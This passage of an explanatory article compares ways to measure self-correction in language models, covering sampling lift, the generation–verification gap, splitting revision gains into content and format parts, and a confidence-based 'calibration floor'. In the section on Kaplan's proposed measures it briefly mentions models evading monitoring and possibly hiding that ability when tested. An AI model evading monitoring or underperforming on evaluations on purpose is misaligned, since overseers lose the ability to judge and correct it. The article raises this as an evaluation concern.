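| 90% | 100.0% | 10.0 |

A small lift can mean that a model has almost no ability or that it has little left to gain. A model that solves one problem in twenty and a model that solves half of them can both have a lift of about 50 points.

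Zhao and colleagues therefore combine it with scores on 20 benchmarks in a linear formula that predicts how well a checkpoint will use software tools after post-training. They took a checkpoint every 50,000 training steps, gave each the same post-training, fitted the formula to the checkpoints before step 500,000, and used it to predict the scores of the later ones. The predictions followed the measured scores, whereas the average of the 20 benchmark scores could keep rising after post-training results had stalled.

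The coding benchmarks received 37.7% of the formula's weight. Such weights are unreliable because the formula has 21 inputs, but a single run has only about nine checkpoints before step 500,000. The formula also applies to only one post-training recipe, so a company that changed its recipe would have to refit the formula.

Neither measure tests self-correction. A model can reach a high pass@k by making many different attempts without checking any of them. On a four-option question, guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%. Researchers could adapt pass@k by having a checkpoint continue from the same faulty solution 16 times and counting how often at least one continuation repairs it. Comparing that rate with the pass@16 of fresh attempts would show whether the checkpoint already produces repairs that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

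### The generation–verification gap

Self-correction requires a model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Mind the Gap* measures this by having a model write many answers to a question, check each one and keep those it rates highly:

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

relative gap = gap ÷ (1 − accuracy of all the answers)

The relative gap accounts for how much room a model has to improve, since a model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point. It is calculated for each question and then averaged.

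The experiments used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question and one check per answer. In the most reliable check, the model reasoned about an answer and then scored it from 1 to 10. With this method, only the relative gap showed the steady rise with pretraining compute mentioned earlier. Asking for the probability that an answer was "Correct" worked less well, and with some versions of that check even Qwen-1.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gained nothing.

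The trend in the relative gap is weaker evidence of better checking than it appears. For example, a checker might always keep 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones while the accuracy of the answers changes.

| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of answers kept | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 | 16.7% |
| 40% | 57.1% | 17.1 | 28.6% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 47.4% |

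The checker is equally good in every row, but the relative gap almost triples and the plain gap rises and then falls. Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, so their higher accuracy could explain part of the measured trend.

A separate experiment avoids the problem by using one model to write the answers and another to check them. When the writing model stayed the same, the gap grew as the checking model became more capable. Stronger models do seem to check better, though this may be partly because they can answer more of the questions themselves.

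The relative gap is also unstable on easy questions, where a single answer can change the score greatly. If 127 of 128 answers are right and the model discards only the wrong one, the relative gap is 100%. If it instead keeps 64 answers, including the wrong one, the relative gap is −100%.

There is still good reason to measure verification directly, because loss may not reflect it, as Davidson and colleagues found with invented facts. But the method takes a lot of computation. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, it requires about 169,000 answers and as many checks for each model. It also doesn't test whether the model can correct its errors, so a model that recognises all of them but can't fix any would score very well.

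### Separating changed answers from readable ones

Repair and damage rates do test revision, but they depend on whether the scoring program can find an answer in the text. Chen and colleagues split the change in accuracy after revision into three parts that add up exactly:

total change = content part + format recovery − format loss

The content part covers questions where both the first and the revised answer are readable. It is the share of all questions whose answer went from wrong to right, minus the share whose answer went from right to wrong. Format recovery counts questions where the first answer was unreadable and the revised answer is right. Format loss counts questions where the first answer was right and the revised answer is unreadable.

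The table shows results for some of their 29 combinations of model and test, in percentage points. Format loss appears as a negative number, and one row does not add up exactly to its total because of rounding. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Model and test | Total change | Content part | Format recovery | Format loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0.0 |
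| Qwen3.5 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, ARC | −2.3 | −5.3 | +3.3 | −0.3 |

The 9-billion-parameter model changed only about 3% of its readable MMLU answers, though it would seem very good at revising them if judged by the total alone. The 2-billion model's score rose by 8 points on the same test even though its changes to readable answers did more harm than good.

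Format problems can also make revision look harmful. With an early set of prompts, models often ran out of space before stating an answer. Revision appeared to lower Qwen3.5 4B's score on GSM8K by 6.8 points, but 6.5 of those points were due to format. With clearer prompts and more space, revision raised the model's score by 1.0 point.

An unreadable answer that becomes readable might also have changed, so the split alone doesn't prove that format caused the gain. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the models' written reasoning as it was and forced the next tokens to be an option letter or a number, which made every answer readable. In the six combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, forcing the answer removed 55% to 85% (median 71%) of the difference between the total change and the content part. The 9-billion-parameter model's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5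 points to 5.3. Some of the remaining difference may be real correction that the content part leaves out, or the forced answer may work as a small extra attempt.

The content part suggests that the larger models harm their answers less, but it gives little evidence that they correct more mistakes. On MMLU, GSM8K and ARC, the models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters changed between 4.5% and 19.9% of their readable answers, and the effect was negative in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters changed at most 3.1%. The comparison includes only four models, and splitting them into two pairs at random would produce a contrast this clear a third of the time.

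Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, had a content part of exactly zero on all five tests, although their total gains ranged from 8.0 to 27.5 points. Between 22% and 49% of their first answers were unreadable, so these results exclude a large share of the questions.

The low rate of change may partly reflect the test conditions. The Qwen models ran with thinking mode off, and the standard instruction asked for only a brief review. But when another version invited the 4-billion-parameter model to work through the problem again, its content part was still zero on MMLU and −0.5 points on GSM8K. Most of the questions were also short and familiar, unlike the logic puzzles on which Claude Haiku 4.5 revised well.

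### When confidence makes revision worthwhile

A model doesn't have to revise every answer. If it revises only those in which it has low confidence, the gain becomes:

gain = share wrong × share of wrong answers revised × repair rate − share right × share of right answers revised × damage rate

The model in the earlier example had 70 right answers out of 100, a repair rate of 20% and a damage rate of 10%, and it lost one point by revising every answer. If it used its confidence to choose which answers to revise, and revised 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, it would repair 4.8 answers and damage 1.4, a gain of 3.4 points.

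The "calibration floor" is the lowest quality of confidence signal at which selective revision would gain at least one point. Chen and colleagues measure this quality as the chance that a wrong answer gets lower confidence than a right one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the 0.8-billion-parameter model on ARC, the floor was 0.836 and the best available signal reached 0.646. The best signal also fell below the floor in the other five combinations with the two smallest models.

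The larger models often had better signals but little room to improve, since even perfect selection would have added at most about 3.6 points. Only Qwen3.5 9B on TriviaQA had both a good enough signal (0.767 against a floor of 0.710) and room to improve, but a rule fixed in advance raised its accuracy on new questions by 0.5 points.

This criterion connects calibration to self-correction, which neither a calibration error nor a repair rate does alone. However, it depends on accurate rates. When the researchers used raw accuracy for two multiple-choice combinations, format recovery inflated the repair rate so much that the floor fell to about 0.002, which even a useless signal would pass.

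### Kaplan's broader set

Kaplan wants to judge finished models by several measures together. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Kaplan also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators at AI companies.

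These measures cover the effects of post-training, which loss leaves out, and they are closer to what a safety limit is meant to control. They also need the upkeep that Pachocki hoped to avoid by using loss. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability when tested for it.

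Like a capability index, the set doesn't separate self-correction from other improvements.

### The measures compared

The table also includes the measures used in the experiments on reflection, blind spots and revision. All those that score a model's answers also need an answer key.

| Measure | Cost | Works on base models? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer loss | One pass over each reference answer | Yes | Wrong answers the model prefers, and any revision |
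| LongPPL | An evaluator model's passes over long documents, then one pass per model tested | Yes | Everything except the use of distant text |
| Loss at moments of correction (a sketch) | Cheap to run, but someone must prepare matched passages | Yes | Objections in other words, and errors unlike those in the passages |
| pass@k and sampling lift | 16 to 32 answers per question | Yes, usually with worked examples in the prompt | Whether the model checks anything, and lucky guesses |
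| Generation–verification gap | 128 answers and 128 checks per question in *Mind the Gap* | Yes, but the smallest models gain nothing | The ability to repair an error |
| Content part of a revision gain | At least two answers per question, plus a check that both are readable | With difficulty, because the model must follow instructions | Real corrections to answers that were unreadable at first |
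| Explicit reflection rate | One continuation per faulty solution, plus a model to label it | Yes, with a cue such as "Wait," | False alarms, silent corrections and failed repairs |
| Blind spot | Two runs per error, plus permission to write part of the model's output | Poorly, because it needs a user's message | False alarms, and errors the model can't fix in either position |
| Repair and damage rates | One revision per answer | Yes, with a suitable cue | How hard the errors are, and whether a fresh attempt would do as well |
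| Kaplan's suggested measures | Many benchmarks, staff time and outside evaluators | Mostly no | Self-correction as a separate ability |
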